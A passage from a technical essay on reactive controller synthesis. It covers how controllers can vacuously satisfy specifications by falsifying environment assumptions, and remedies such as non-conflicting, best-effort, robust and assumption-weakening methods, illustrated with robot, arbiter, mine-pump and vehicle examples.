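| Enforces the implication | Blocks the road and delivers nothing |
| Enforces the implication and keeps the guarantee possible | Blocks the road but always delivers printing supplies, in case the computer recovers by itself |
| Enforces the implication and keeps the assumption possible | Leaves the road clear and sends a technician with supplies |
| Enforces the guarantee | Delivers new computers but blocks the road |
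| Enforces the guarantee and keeps the assumption possible | Delivers new computers and leaves the road clear |
| Enforces both | Impossible here, since the provider does not control all the traffic |

The blocking robot is at the lowest of these levels. The robot that steps back once is also there, because after it returns to S, neither the assumption nor the guarantee is still possible. The honest robot enforces the implication and keeps the assumption possible. The hierarchy therefore separates two robots that the vacuity check could not distinguish.

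Two of the correct levels cannot be ranked against each other. A provider who delivers new computers behind a roadblock serves the customer whatever happens, while one who sends a technician interferes with nobody but depends on the assumption. Bloem and colleagues say the choice between them depends on the application.

Their synthesis procedure finds the highest level that a controller can enforce from the start, and moves to a higher level during the run if the environment's behavior makes one available. For example, a system may have to trigger a sequence of environment actions once, and the environment may violate the assumption by performing them incorrectly. Before the sequence, the controller can't guarantee that the assumption will remain satisfiable. If the environment completes the sequence correctly, the controller can guarantee this from then on by never triggering the sequence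 again.

For LTL the procedure takes doubly exponential time, like ordinary synthesis. Because this is too slow for robotics, Ehlers and colleagues modified the GR(1) algorithm to handle one form of cooperation, in which some continuation always satisfies both the assumption and the guarantee. The modified algorithm still runs in singly exponential time, and they report that it was practical on a complex delivery scenario. Their cooperative patrol robot may corner the obstacle for a while but must eventually let it out.

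### Non-conflicting controllers

Majumdar and colleagues reached a similar requirement from supervisory control, the branch of control theory that restricts the events a machine may perform. Let L be the set of traces a controller can produce, and let L_A be the traces in L on which the environment's liveness assumptions hold. The controller is non-conflicting if

prefixes(L) = prefixes(L_A).

In words, every finite history the controller can produce has a continuation on which the assumptions hold. A controller that meets this condition and is also correct is at the honest robot's level of the hierarchy.

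No additional LTL guarantee can express this requirement, because it concerns the whole set of traces. The trace in which the honest robot waits in A and the door never opens is acceptable because other traces branch off from it at every step. If we removed those other traces, this trace would not change, but the set would no longer be non-conflicting.

The synthesis algorithm therefore has to change. Majumdar and colleagues' fourth fixed point tests whether the environment can get out of the states in which the agent waits. For one assumption goal a and one guarantee goal g, and written for whole steps like the earlier formula, the winning states are

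νZ μY νX μW [(g ∧ Cpre Z) ∨ Cpre Y ∨ (¬a ∧ Pre W ∧ Cpre(W ∨ (X ∧ ¬a)))].

Pre W contains the states from which some move by the environment and some answer by the agent lead into W. The last option now requires that the agent can keep the play in W or in other states of X where a is false, as before, and also that the play can enter W. Since W is a least fixed point, it is built up from states that already make progress, so every state in it has a finite path to progress.

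In the door example, with the goal "the robot is in B", W grows as follows:

- The states with the robot in B enter W because the goal is true there.
- The state with the door closed and the robot in A enters next, because the environment may open the door and the robot can then cross to B.
- The state with the door closed and the robot at S enters after that, because the robot can step back into A.

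The standard algorithm added the last two states in the same round, so their order did not require the controller to leave S. Here the controller must move to a state that was added earlier whenever it can make progress, so from S it moves back to A. It waits in A, since going to S would take it further from the goal. This excludes both the blocking robot and the robot that returns to S after one attempt.

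An agent might still be able to achieve all its goals forever while the environment can no longer achieve its own. Majumdar and colleagues check for this and, where necessary, add the affected assumption goals to the agent's goals. This doesn't make the implication harder to satisfy, because the agent must achieve its goals only when the assumption holds. The door specification doesn't need this step, since the robot can't keep changing rooms unless the door keeps opening.

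The worst-case number of symbolic steps grows as it does for the standard algorithm. To test performance in practice, Majumdar and colleagues enlarged the maze in which the robot had parked on a cell that the moving obstacle needed to visit. They also made a version in which the obstacle could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot could no longer block it. The table gives the number of states in each controller and the time needed to compute it.

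| Maze (columns × rows) | Blocking possible: standard | Blocking possible: non-conflicting | Blocking impossible: standard | Blocking impossible: non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10, under 1 s | 46, under 1 s | 35, under 1 s | 50, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34, under 1 s | 1,401, 8 s | 1,119, 1 s | 1,513, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64, 21 s | 5,799, 201 s | 3,926, 37 s | 6,000, 163 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94, under 1 s | 2,144, 4 s | 744, under 1 s | 2,318, 4 s |
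| 63 × 2 | 397, under 1 s | 14,259, 32 s | 4,938, 2 s | 15,465, 54 s |

Wherever blocking was possible, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked. These controllers are small because parking is simple. In the 3 × 20 maze, the non-conflicting controller had about 90 times as many states as the blocking one, but only about one and a half times as many as the standard controller when blocking was impossible. Most of the extra states are therefore needed to do the task, which the blocking controller doesn't do. The difference in running time is more persistent. Even when blocking was impossible, the new algorithm took over four times as long as the standard one in that maze.

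These mazes are all variations on one puzzle that the researchers built to show the problem, so we can't infer from the results how often blocking occurs in engineers' own specifications. But the results do show that a standard tool will use blocking when it is easy.

### Related kinds of controller

In 2010, Chatterjee, Horn and Löding introduced obliging games, which have a similar requirement. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the main difference is that the agent in an obliging game has to win whether or not the environment fulfills its assumptions, which makes the games harder to win. The honest robot, for example, would lose, because it can't reach B if the environment leaves the door shut.

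Gorenstein and colleagues showed in 2024 how to synthesize what they call kind controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when the specification allows it. They also developed heuristics that quickly detect non-well-separation. An engineer can then check the specification for this flaw before synthesis and still get a kind controller if the flaw remains.

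Other researchers treat the environment as a second system with its own goals and compute strategies for both. Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed assume-guarantee synthesis, in which each of two processes must work with any partner that meets the partner's own specification. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which one process raises a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row, and the other must repeat the signal one step later. If the first process raises its signal every third step, the second could follow the same fixed schedule. But it would then fail with a partner that raises the signal every second step, so the only acceptable solution is to read the signal and copy it. Rational synthesis would accept the fixed schedule because the first process has no reason to change its behavior. Bloem and colleagues find this unsatisfactory for modular design, where another team may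 replace a component with another that meets the same specification.

### Assumptions as sets of strategies

The remedies so far treat an assumption as a set of traces and stop the agent from leaving that set. *Synthesis under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) instead defines an assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies. An agent achieves its goal under the assumption if it succeeds against every strategy in the set. The agent can't falsify such an assumption, because its actions don't change which strategy the environment is following.

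An engineer can still write the assumption as an LTL formula. The formula then stands for all environment strategies that make it true whatever the agent does. If no such strategy exists, the formula isn't an assumption. In our example, "the door is open infinitely often" therefore isn't an assumption, but the repaired formula is. The environment can make the repaired formula true by opening the door whenever the rules allow, and the blocking robot fails against that strategy because it never visits A or B.

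Aminof and colleagues compare their definition with ordinary synthesis for the implication from assumption to goal. If the assumption is legitimate, an agent strategy exists under one definition exactly when one exists under the other, so engineers can keep using existing tools. Every strategy that satisfies the implication also achieves the goal under the assumption, but some strategies that achieve the goal under the assumption don't satisfy the implication.

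A variant of the door example, in which the door starts open, shows the difference. The environment can now ensure that the door is open infinitely often, as long as it never closes the door while the robot is in A or at S. If it did, the robot could stand at S and keep the door shut. Consider a robot that patrols both rooms but stays in A forever if the door ever closes while it is there. This robot succeeds against every environment strategy that guarantees the assumption, because such a strategy never closes the door while the robot is in A. But the robot doesn't satisfy the implication, because another environment might close the door while the robot is in A and then open it again infinitely often. The assumption would then hold, and the robot would not reach B.

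The careless environment also matters for non-interference. A robot that stands at S for good whenever the door closes on it satisfies the implication, so Aminof and colleagues' definition accepts it too. The definition makes the environment responsible for not giving the robot this opportunity. It may be reasonable to expect such care from a door controller built to a specification, but the definition would not protect a person who closes a door without thinking of the robot. The well-separation check would flag the specification, since the robot can force a violation from a state that the environment can reach.

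*LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to environments that contain several other agents. The agent we are designing assumes that the physical world follows some strategy that enforces the world's specification, and that each of the other agents follows some strategy that achieves its own goal in that world. It doesn't assume that the others know its goal or one another's. The synthesis problem remains complete for doubly exponential time, like ordinary LTL synthesis.

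In the extension, a trace is compatible with the assumption about the world if it satisfies the world's formula and if, at every point along it, the world still has a strategy for enforcing that formula. When the door starts open, this excludes any trace on which the door closes while the robot could hold it shut, even if the door later opens. Aminof and colleagues prove that the agent's acceptable strategies are exactly those whose compatible traces all satisfy its goal. An analogous condition covers the other agents.

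The framework requires every other agent to be able to achieve its goal regardless of what its peers do. In Majumdar and colleagues' maze, the second robot can't, because ours could park on a corner it has to visit. So its goal isn't an admissible assumption, although both robots can easily succeed if they make way for each other. Aminof and colleagues can let some agents make assumptions about others, in any number of layers, as long as the assumptions don't form a circle, as they do when two robots must each rely on the other to make way.

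### Objections to the view

Bloem and colleagues concede that forcing a violation of the assumptions may be legitimate against a true adversary. Suppose a guard robot has to search every room again and again, on the assumption that an intruder keeps moving and so doesn't obstruct any room forever. The robot's owner would want it to corner the intruder, even though this makes the assumption fail. A non-conflicting controller would have to leave the intruder a way out, but the designer could explicitly allow cornering by adding "or the intruder is cornered" to the guarantee. Non-interference therefore seems a better default than unlimited interference.

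A specification may also have an ordinary controller but no non-conflicting one, and this sometimes reveals a mistake in the specification. Suppose the engineer adds a goal to visit a third room, C, but forgets to give it an entrance. The blocking robot still satisfies the specification, so standard synthesis reports success. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm would report that no suitable controller exists, because the robot must visit C whenever the door keeps opening but has no way in.

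In other cases interference is unavoidable. If a robot's rules require it to park permanently in a corner once its battery is worn out, and the specification assumes that another robot keeps visiting that corner, a controller that obeys the rules has to make the assumption fail. The best-effort definition permits this, but non-conflictingness forbids it. Majumdar and colleagues suggest looking for a controller that interferes as little as possible when no non-conflicting one exists, but leave the problem open.

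Even when such a controller exists, the requirement ensures only that the environment could meet its assumptions, so a robot may stand at S for a million steps and then leave. Meeting the assumptions may also require moves that the real environment can't make. Majumdar and colleagues point out that their maze controller sometimes waits in the middle passage and leaves the obstacle a path only to the upper right corner. If the obstacle were a robot that first had to recharge in the lower left corner, the controller would block it, despite being non-conflicting in a model that leaves out recharging.

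Non-interference also doesn't constrain what the agent does when an assumption fails for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the door jams, the honest robot waits in A forever, and its controller still counts as non-conflicting because the model allows the door to open at any step. The flight control system that stops serving all planes when the 101st arrives has not interfered with any assumption either.

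## The robustness view: the agent still owes something after an assumption fails

A non-conflicting controller may let the robot wait forever behind a jammed door, even when it could still clean other rooms. On the robustness view, this is not enough. Assumptions fail because of faults, accidents and oversights by the people who wrote them, and when they do, the agent should still carry out as much of its task as it can.

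### One forbidden input

Bloem and colleagues make the case with the arbiter that must never grant two requests at once. Its guarantee and its assumption are

G((r₀ → g₀) ∧ (r₁ → g₁) ∧ ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁)) and G ¬(r₀ ∧ r₁).

Suppose both requests arrive together once, at step 2. Two arbiters might respond as follows.

| Step | Requests | Lazy arbiter | Diligent arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₀ | g₀ | g₀ |
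| 2 | r₀ and r₁ | nothing | g₀ |
| 3 | r₁ | nothing | g₁ |
| 4 | r₀ | nothing | g₀ |

Both arbiters satisfy the implication, even if the lazy one never grants anything again. Bloem and colleagues therefore revise the payoffs so that a system gains by meeting its guarantee whatever the environment does:

| | Assumption fails | Assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee fails | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantee holds | 2 | 2 |

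These payoffs favor a flight control system that serves all 101 planes, when it can, over one that stops working. But they don't distinguish between the two arbiters, because no arbiter can serve both requests at step 2. The guarantee as a whole therefore fails, and both arbiters get a payoff of 1. To prefer the diligent one, we have to measure how badly each side breaks its part of the specification.

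### Limiting the damage

Robust synthesis bounds the system's violations in terms of the environment's. For safety properties, a natural measure is the number of steps at which a property is violated. The diligent arbiter has one violating step for every double request, a ratio of 1, and no arbiter can do better. The lazy arbiter's ratio has no limit, because it can ignore any number of requests after one double request.

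The result depends on whether we count bad steps or violated properties. An arbiter that drops both requests at step 2 also has only one bad step, so it scores as well as the diligent one. Counting violated properties would distinguish them, since this arbiter fails both clients at that step.

Robust synthesis can also allow lazy controllers because it optimizes only the worst case. Bloem and colleagues point out that the flight control system might handle far more than 100 planes as long as they don't all signal an emergency at once. If they do, it may have to turn some away. A controller that turns away just as many when they don't has the same worst case, so the measure ranks it no lower than one that accepts more planes.

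A k-resilient system must meet its guarantees in full as long as the environment breaks its safety assumptions at most k times between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover. Ehlers and Topcu introduced this requirement for GR(1) in 2014. Suppose a buffer has room for four items, a controller can remove two per step, and the specification assumes that at most one arrives per step. If three arrive, one is left over after the removal, and if three arrive again at the next step, two are left over. A third such step would bring the total to five, and the buffer would overflow. Two normal steps clear a backlog of two, so the buffer can tolerate two such arrivals between recovery periods of two steps. When tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, Ehlers and Topcu's method finds all the best trade-offs.

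An engineer can also add recovery transitions to a finished controller, for example to one of Wiltsche's state machines that would otherwise halt at an excluded input. The controller then responds to the input whenever it can do so without endangering its later guarantees. However, because it wasn't designed for such inputs, it may already be in a state where no such response exists.

Liveness assumptions and guarantees don't fit these measures, because they never fail at a particular step. One method allows the system to break its safety guarantees only finitely often if the environment breaks its safety assumptions only finitely often. Any violation by the environment could be the last, so the controller has to return to meeting its guarantees after each one. This rules out the lazy arbiter. But the method assumes that the liveness assumptions themselves always hold, so it doesn't help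 when the door jams.

### Goals that the agent cannot enforce

In the case of the jammed door, we could drop the assumption and ask the robot to do its best. No strategy can guarantee visits to both rooms if the door may stay shut, but some strategies are still better than others. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, give algorithms for finding the good ones. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy dominates it. (D'Ippolito and co-authors used the same term for controllers that don't interfere with assumptions unnecessarily, which is a different requirement.)

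We can check this condition one history at a time. After a given history, a strategy may achieve the goal against every environment that fits the history, against only some of them, or against none. A strategy is best-effort if, after every history it can produce, no other strategy could be in a better one of these three classes from that point on. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out, such a strategy takes advantage of cooperation. If the environment's moves make the goal enforceable, the strategy enforces it.

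The honest robot is best-effort for the goal of visiting both rooms infinitely often, without any assumption about the door opening. It succeeds if the door keeps opening, and nothing it does prevents that. The blocking robot never succeeds, so the honest robot dominates it. The robot that steps back once and then returns to S for good isn't best-effort either, because it can no longer succeed after its return, while a robot that stepped back again still could.

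A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no winning strategy does. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves this by starting with any strategy and repeatedly finding a history after which it does worse than necessary, then replacing its behavior from there on with the best available. The limit of these replacements is a best-effort strategy. Finding a best-effort strategy is no harder in the worst case than ordinary LTL synthesis, since both problems are complete for doubly exponential time.

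*Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) considers input sequences rather than environment strategies. An input sequence is hopeful if some output sequence would satisfy the specification together with it. A system is good enough if it satisfies the specification on every hopeful input sequence. In the door example, let the inputs be the environment's attempts to open the door. If the attempts continue forever, the input is hopeful, and a good-enough robot has to visit both rooms. The honest robot does, but the two robots that end up at S don't.

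For infinite traces, ordinary synthesis can handle this with the formula (∃O φ) → φ, where O stands for the system's outputs. The assumption, ∃O φ, is computed from the guarantee φ and holds whenever some outputs would have satisfied φ. The system can't make it false, because it depends only on the inputs. *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) proves that this reduction fails for finite traces and gives another method for them.

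A good-enough system doesn't always exist. Suppose a system's first output must match its second input. Every input sequence is hopeful, because some output would have been right, but no system can guarantee that output before the second input arrives. Best-effort synthesis accepts any guess, since each is right against some environments.

Neither approach helps with the two-request arbiter, because both treat success as all or nothing. After a double request, no outputs can satisfy the guarantee. The input is therefore not hopeful, and no strategy ranks above another, so the arbiter may ignore every later request. Putting the assumption back also removes the benefit in other cases. If some strategy achieves the goal in every environment that fits the assumption, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, and how they perform in other environments doesn't matter. *Synthesizing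 Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by allowing several assumptions, even contradictory ones, so a designer could include both a door that works and a door that may jam.

An agent can also ask for help. Bloem and colleagues describe a controller, proposed by Li and others, for cars and aircraft with a human operator. The controller computes a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to force a failure, and monitors whether the real environment is following it. It alerts the operator only when the environment is doing so, a set number of steps before a failure could occur.

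### Estimating which liveness assumptions hold

All of this is harder when the broken assumption is a liveness property, such as the assumption that a door will keep opening, because no monitor can be certain whether it holds. However long the robot has waited, the door may still open, and even if the door has just opened, it may never open again. The robot must still decide at some point whether to keep waiting.

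Krishna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a repeated game of matching pennies. In each round the agent shows heads or tails, and the environment sees this choice before showing a side or passing. The agent must match the environment on each side infinitely often, assuming that the environment shows each side infinitely often. To win, the agent must eventually settle into showing heads until it gets a match, then tails until it gets a match, and so on. If the environment stops showing heads for good, the agent ends up showing heads forever and gets no more matches, even if the environment shows tails every other round. The agent has still satisfied its specification because the assumption failed, but it could have had infinitely many matches on tails.

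One could ask for a single fixed strategy that meets as many guarantees as possible, whichever assumptions hold. The known method encodes this as requirements such as "if at least two doors keep opening, the robot keeps visiting at least three rooms". Each "at least" covers many combinations of doors, and the requirements become much longer when translated into a form a synthesis program can solve. Krishna and colleagues calculate that the method takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, whether or not the strategy must also be non-conflicting. This is an upper bound for one method, and nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

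A fixed strategy of this kind also plans for the worst. A hostile environment could open each door when the robot is far away and shut it when the robot approaches, so the strategy might guarantee nothing. Krishna and colleagues instead assume that the environment is non-adversarial, which they define by two conditions:

- The environment meets a fixed set of assumptions, and this set is the same whichever non-conflicting strategy the agent uses.
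- For any fixed strategy of the agent, there is a number N such that each assumption in the set comes true at least once every N steps. The agent doesn't need to know N.

The first condition excludes the hostile doors, because whether they keep opening depends on the robot's strategy. A robot that waits by one forever will never see it open, but if the robot roams about, the door can open again and again. For the same reason, the condition also excludes some helpful environments, such as a person who opens a door only when the robot is waiting in front of it.

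Before deployment, a program computes a library with one strategy for each subset of the assumptions. It solves a game for every pair of a subset of guarantees and a subset of assumptions. In each game, the agent must achieve those guarantees if those assumptions hold. It must also leave the environment able to meet all its assumptions, and it must never enter a state from which it could no longer win under the original specification. The program tries larger sets of guarantees first, so the first strategy it finds for a given state and set of assumptions achieves as many guarantees as possible. The computation takes singly exponential time, but ten assumptions and ten guarantees would already require about a million games. The method also counts guarantees without weighing them, so it treats visits to a charging station and to a spare room as equally important.

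During the run, a monitor for each assumption keeps a score w between 0 and 1 and a decay rate α. Whenever the assumption's goal is true, the monitor resets w to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ below 1. Otherwise, it multiplies w by 1 − α. Each success therefore slows the later decay of w. Krishna and colleagues used a starting α of 0.5 and λ = 0.9 in their experiments. The following figures use these values for a door that opens every fifth step.

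| Openings so far | Decay rate | Lowest score before the next opening | If the door jams, steps until the score is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 48 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.99 | about 1,160 |

If the gaps between openings have a fixed upper limit, the lowest scores approach 1. If the door stops opening, the rate stops falling and the score shrinks to 0. Krishna and colleagues prove both results, and extend them to gaps that grow more slowly than exponentially. The monitor is right in the long run but may be wrong at any given moment. Another drawback, shown in the table, is that the robot takes longer to give up on a door that has worked for longer.

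The controller combines the scores into a probability for each set of assumptions. For a non-empty set B, it takes the lowest score in B and subtracts either the highest score outside B or a small bias γ = 1/ln(3 + t) at step t, whichever is larger. It converts the result s into a weight (1 + s)/(1 − s), then divides each weight by the sum of all weights to get the probabilities. A separate monitor covers the possibility that no assumption holds. At every step, the controller draws a set at random with these probabilities and makes the move the library prescribes for that set.

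Suppose at step 200 of the pennies game the score is 1 for tails and 0 for heads. The bias is then about 0.19. The set containing only tails gets s = 0.81 and weight 9.6, and the set containing both sides gets s = −0.19 and weight 0.7. The other two sets get weight 0. The controller therefore uses the strategy for tails with probability 93%.

Krishna and colleagues prove that in a non-adversarial environment, with probability 1, this controller satisfies the original specification, leaves the environment able to meet its assumptions, and converges to the library strategy for the assumptions that the environment meets. The proof is difficult because the controller's moves depend on the monitors' scores and also affect what the monitors observe. If the controller initially picks the wrong set of assumptions and enters a part of the game that it can't leave, the theorem only requires it to do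 as well as possible there.

Krishna and colleagues compared their tool, Grace, with their own implementation of the doubly exponential method. They measured synthesis time, with a one-hour limit, and the average number of steps until the controller's probability of using the right strategy rose above 99% and stayed there. The table gives about half of their twelve results, with the numbers of assumptions and guarantees in brackets.

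| Benchmark | Grace | Fixed strategy | Steps to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 6.6 s | 1.4 s | 193 |
| Lift (2, 2) | 6.3 s | 2.4 s | 97 |
| Lift (3, 3) | 275 s | 390 s | 198 |
| Scheduler (2, 2) | 7.0 s | 13.4 s | 124 |
| Scheduler (3, 3) | 2,787 s | over 1 hour | 274 |
| Dining philosophers (3, 3) | 635 s | 992 s | 218 |

Grace was faster on eight of the twelve benchmarks, usually by a wider margin on larger problems. But the largest game had only 54 states, and Grace took 46 minutes on the slowest benchmark.

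The step counts don't follow from the published formulas. In the pennies game, the bias caps the probability of any strategy at about 93% at step 200, even if the monitors' scores are perfect. The bias shrinks so slowly that reaching 99% would take more than 10²⁰ steps. The simulations presumably used a smaller bias or none, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the controller covered by the theorem would adapt.

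### Weakening the specification after a violation

Krishna and colleagues keep the specification and change the strategy, whereas Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, change the specification. Given a realizable specification and a recorded trace that violates its assumptions, they look for weaker assumptions that allow the trace, and weaken the guarantees only as far as necessary to keep the specification realizable.

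Their main example is a bus arbiter for two clients, in which a third party can lock the bus by switching off a signal a ("active"). The guarantees are that every request is eventually granted, that the arbiter never grants the bus to both clients at once, and that it grants nothing while the bus is locked. The assumption, G a, is that the bus is always active. If the bus is locked at the first step, the assumption fails, and the arbiter no longer has to meet any of the guarantees.

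Buckworth and colleagues treated the same example in 2023. Their method dropped the assumption, found that the specification had become unrealizable, and then also dropped the rule against grants while the bus is locked, so the repaired arbiter ignores the lock. Georgescu and colleagues point out that this method stops at the first solution it finds and never tries replacing "always" with "infinitely often". That change gives the assumption GF a, that the bus keeps becoming active, which allows the observed trace without dropping any guarantee. The arbiter can meet them all by waiting until the bus is active and then serving the clients in turn.

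They also mention another repair that they believe keeps every guarantee, the assumption that the bus is active whenever a client has a grant:

G((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a).

This repair is worse than it looks because the formula is logically equivalent to the guarantee that the arbiter grants nothing while the bus is locked. If a client makes a request and the bus stays locked forever, an arbiter that respects the lock keeps the assumption true but never answers the request, so it loses. It can win only by granting the bus while it is locked, which makes the assumption false.

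The search weakens a formula by adding a condition to the "if" part, adding an alternative to the "then" part, or replacing "now" with "eventually". If the result is unrealizable, the program computes a counterstrategy, takes from it a finite run in which the environment forces the system to break a guarantee, and weakens the guarantees until they allow that run. It repeats this until the specification is realizable.

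Among the solutions, Georgescu and colleagues prefer those with stronger guarantees. When the guarantees are equal, they prefer stronger assumptions, which is the opposite of the usual advice. They argue that one bad trace is little evidence for a broad change, and that a broad change in the wrong direction can cause problems later. In one of their examples, an engineer can weaken G a to either G(a ∨ b) or GF a and keep every guarantee. If a later trace violates both, the natural next step is GF(a ∨ b), but with this assumption the specification is unrealizable, so the engineer has to drop a guarantee.

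The bus arbiter illustrates the drawback of this preference. Its final specification assumes GF a and also that the bus is locked only when there are no requests or grants. If someone locks the bus during a request, the second assumption fails and the specification again requires nothing of the arbiter, even though GF a alone would have been enough to keep every guarantee.

Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on five small specifications and compared it with a baseline that only deletes formulas. They preferred the method's result in all five cases, by their own criteria. The search is slow, and it went through more than 4,500 candidate specifications for a mine pump. They therefore recommend using the method in advance, for violations that engineers can foresee, rather than while a system is running.

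The mine pump also shows a more serious problem. The pump must be on one step after the water is high and off one step after methane appears, because running it in methane could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. After a trace in which they do, the baseline has to give up one of the two rules. The new method returns a single specification, which Georgescu and colleagues count as better than giving up either rule. It assumes that high water and methane never occur together while the pump is on, and it allows the pump to be on one step after methane if both are still present.

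Suppose both dangers appear at the first step after the start. If the controller leaves the pump off and both dangers then disappear, the rules require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, so the controller loses. It can avoid this only by switching the pump on immediately, while methane is present. This breaks none of the controller's rules, which concern only the following step, but it makes the new assumption false. Every controller that satisfies the repaired specification therefore runs the pump in methane to make its own assumption fail.

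## Where assumptions come from and whether they describe the real environment

Georgescu and colleagues' program accepted the mine pump's new assumption because the assumption allowed one recorded trace and made the specification realizable. Nobody measured how water and methane behave in the mine. Engineers often find assumptions in a similar way. They first let the environment do anything, and the synthesis program reports that no controller can satisfy the specification. They then add an assumption that rules out the environment's counterstrategy, and repeat this until the specification is realizable.

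An assumption found this way is chosen because it makes the proof work, but readers of the finished specification may take it for a fact about the world. If it is false where the agent works, the specification may require nothing of the agent there.

*Assumptions weaken properties* (Computer Things newsletter, 2026) points out that each added assumption also weakens the result. A system that always meets its guarantee also meets it under an assumption, but one that meets it under an assumption may fail to when the assumption is false.

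### A true theorem that does not apply

Suppose a delivery vehicle drives at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and can see 12 m ahead. It brakes as soon as it sees an obstacle, and it must guarantee that it is never moving when it touches one. Stopping takes 10/5 = 2 seconds and 10²/(2 · 5) = 10 m. If obstacles stand still, the vehicle stops 2 m short of them and is provably safe.

Now suppose an obstacle approaches at 3 m/s. It covers 6 m while the vehicle brakes, so the vehicle needs to see 16 m ahead. If it can see only 12 m, the two collide after 1.2 seconds, when the vehicle is still moving at 4 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this street because it assumes that obstacles stand still.

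The checks described so far would not reveal the problem, so someone has to look at the street to find it. The assumption is satisfiable, and the vehicle does nothing to make it fail. The vehicle also does brake for obstacles, so the pass is not vacuous.

If obstacles approach at up to u m/s, a vehicle driving at 10 m/s must be able to see at least 10 + 2u meters ahead. If it can see only 12 meters ahead, its highest safe speed is √(u² + 120) − u m/s.

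| Fastest approaching obstacle | Sight needed at 10 m/s | Highest safe speed with 12 m of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 10 m | 10.9 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 12 m | 10.0 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 16 m | 8.3 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 20 m | 7.0 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 4.8 m/s |

The second row gives the weakest limit on obstacle speed that keeps the vehicle safe at 10 m/s with 12 m of sight. A program searching for such a limit would return 1 m/s for both an empty warehouse and a street full of cyclists, because the limit depends only on the vehicle's speed, brakes and sensor. The calculation also assumes the vehicle reacts instantly. A half-second delay would add 5 m to the sight distance the vehicle needs, even if obstacles stood still.

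### Weakest assumptions

Chatterjee and colleagues derive assumptions "from the specification alone". They want an assumption that the system cannot make false and that restricts the environment as little as possible.

This aim is hard to make precise. In one of their examples, simplified from a hardware design, every request must lead to a grant at some later step. The system may not give a grant one step after a cancel signal or after another grant. The environment can win by sending cancel at every step. Possible assumptions include the following:

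- G ¬cancel: nobody ever cancels. This is sufficient, but a system built on it would simply ignore the cancel signal.
- GF ¬cancel: the cancel signal is off infinitely often. This is sufficient too, but it restricts the environment even when there are no requests.
- G(req → F ¬cancel): after every request, the cancel signal is off at that step or later. This is not sufficient. The signal may be off only at the step of the request, and if the system uses this chance to give a grant, the environment can send a second request at the same moment and then cancel forever.
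- G(req → XF ¬cancel): after every request, the cancel signal is off at some later step. This is sufficient.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that there are infinitely many sufficient assumptions between the last two.

There may also be no single weakest assumption. An example is the specification (out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂), in which the system controls "out". It is like requiring a robot to choose one of two doors and stand in front of it until it opens. It is sufficient to assume that the left door eventually opens, since the robot can wait there, or to assume the same of the right door. But it isn't sufficient to assume only that at least one of them opens, because the robot wouldn't know which to choose. A unique weakest assumption would have to allow everything that either of the first two assumptions allows, so it would be too weak.

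The difficulty arises because, in synthesis, the controller doesn't exist yet. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, start with a finished component and a safety property, and compute the weakest assumption, which describes exactly the environments in which the component has the property. For example, if a component always takes a lock before it writes to a shared variable, the computed assumption is that the environment does so too. Similarly, a robot that has already chosen the left door has one weakest assumption, that the left door opens. Before the controller is chosen, each possible controller may have a different weakest assumption.

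Even a clearly weaker assumption may not be better. Suppose a system must turn its output on one step after each input, but may never have it on for two steps in a row. It can't do both if inputs arrive at two consecutive steps, so the natural assumption is that they never do. A weaker assumption is that either inputs never arrive at consecutive steps or the system at some point turns its output on without an input one step earlier. If the system ever did this, the environment could send two inputs in a row without violating the assumption, and the system would fail. The system must therefore never turn its output on without an input one step earlier, so the weaker assumption gives the environment more freedom by restricting the system.

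Chatterjee and colleagues restrict individual environment moves in the game between the system and the environment. They first forbid every move after which the two could no longer satisfy the specification even by cooperating. They then choose some of the remaining moves and require the environment to make each of them infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so they look for a set from which no move can be removed.

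We can apply this to the robot and the door, without the original assumption that the door keeps opening. The first step forbids nothing, because the robot could still visit both rooms from every state if the door opened when needed. The second step has to cover two moves: opening a closed door while the robot is in A, and opening it while the robot is in B. The assumption for room A is that if the robot is in A with the door closed infinitely often, the door opens infinitely often while the robot is there. The robot that stands at S forever doesn't violate this assumption, so it still has to visit both rooms, and it loses because it doesn't. Unlike "the door is open infinitely often", this assumption takes the robot's position into account.

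This is a better assumption, but it comes from the rules of the game and the robot's task. The calculation gives the same result even if the real door jams or its owner locks it permanently.

### Working back from a counterstrategy

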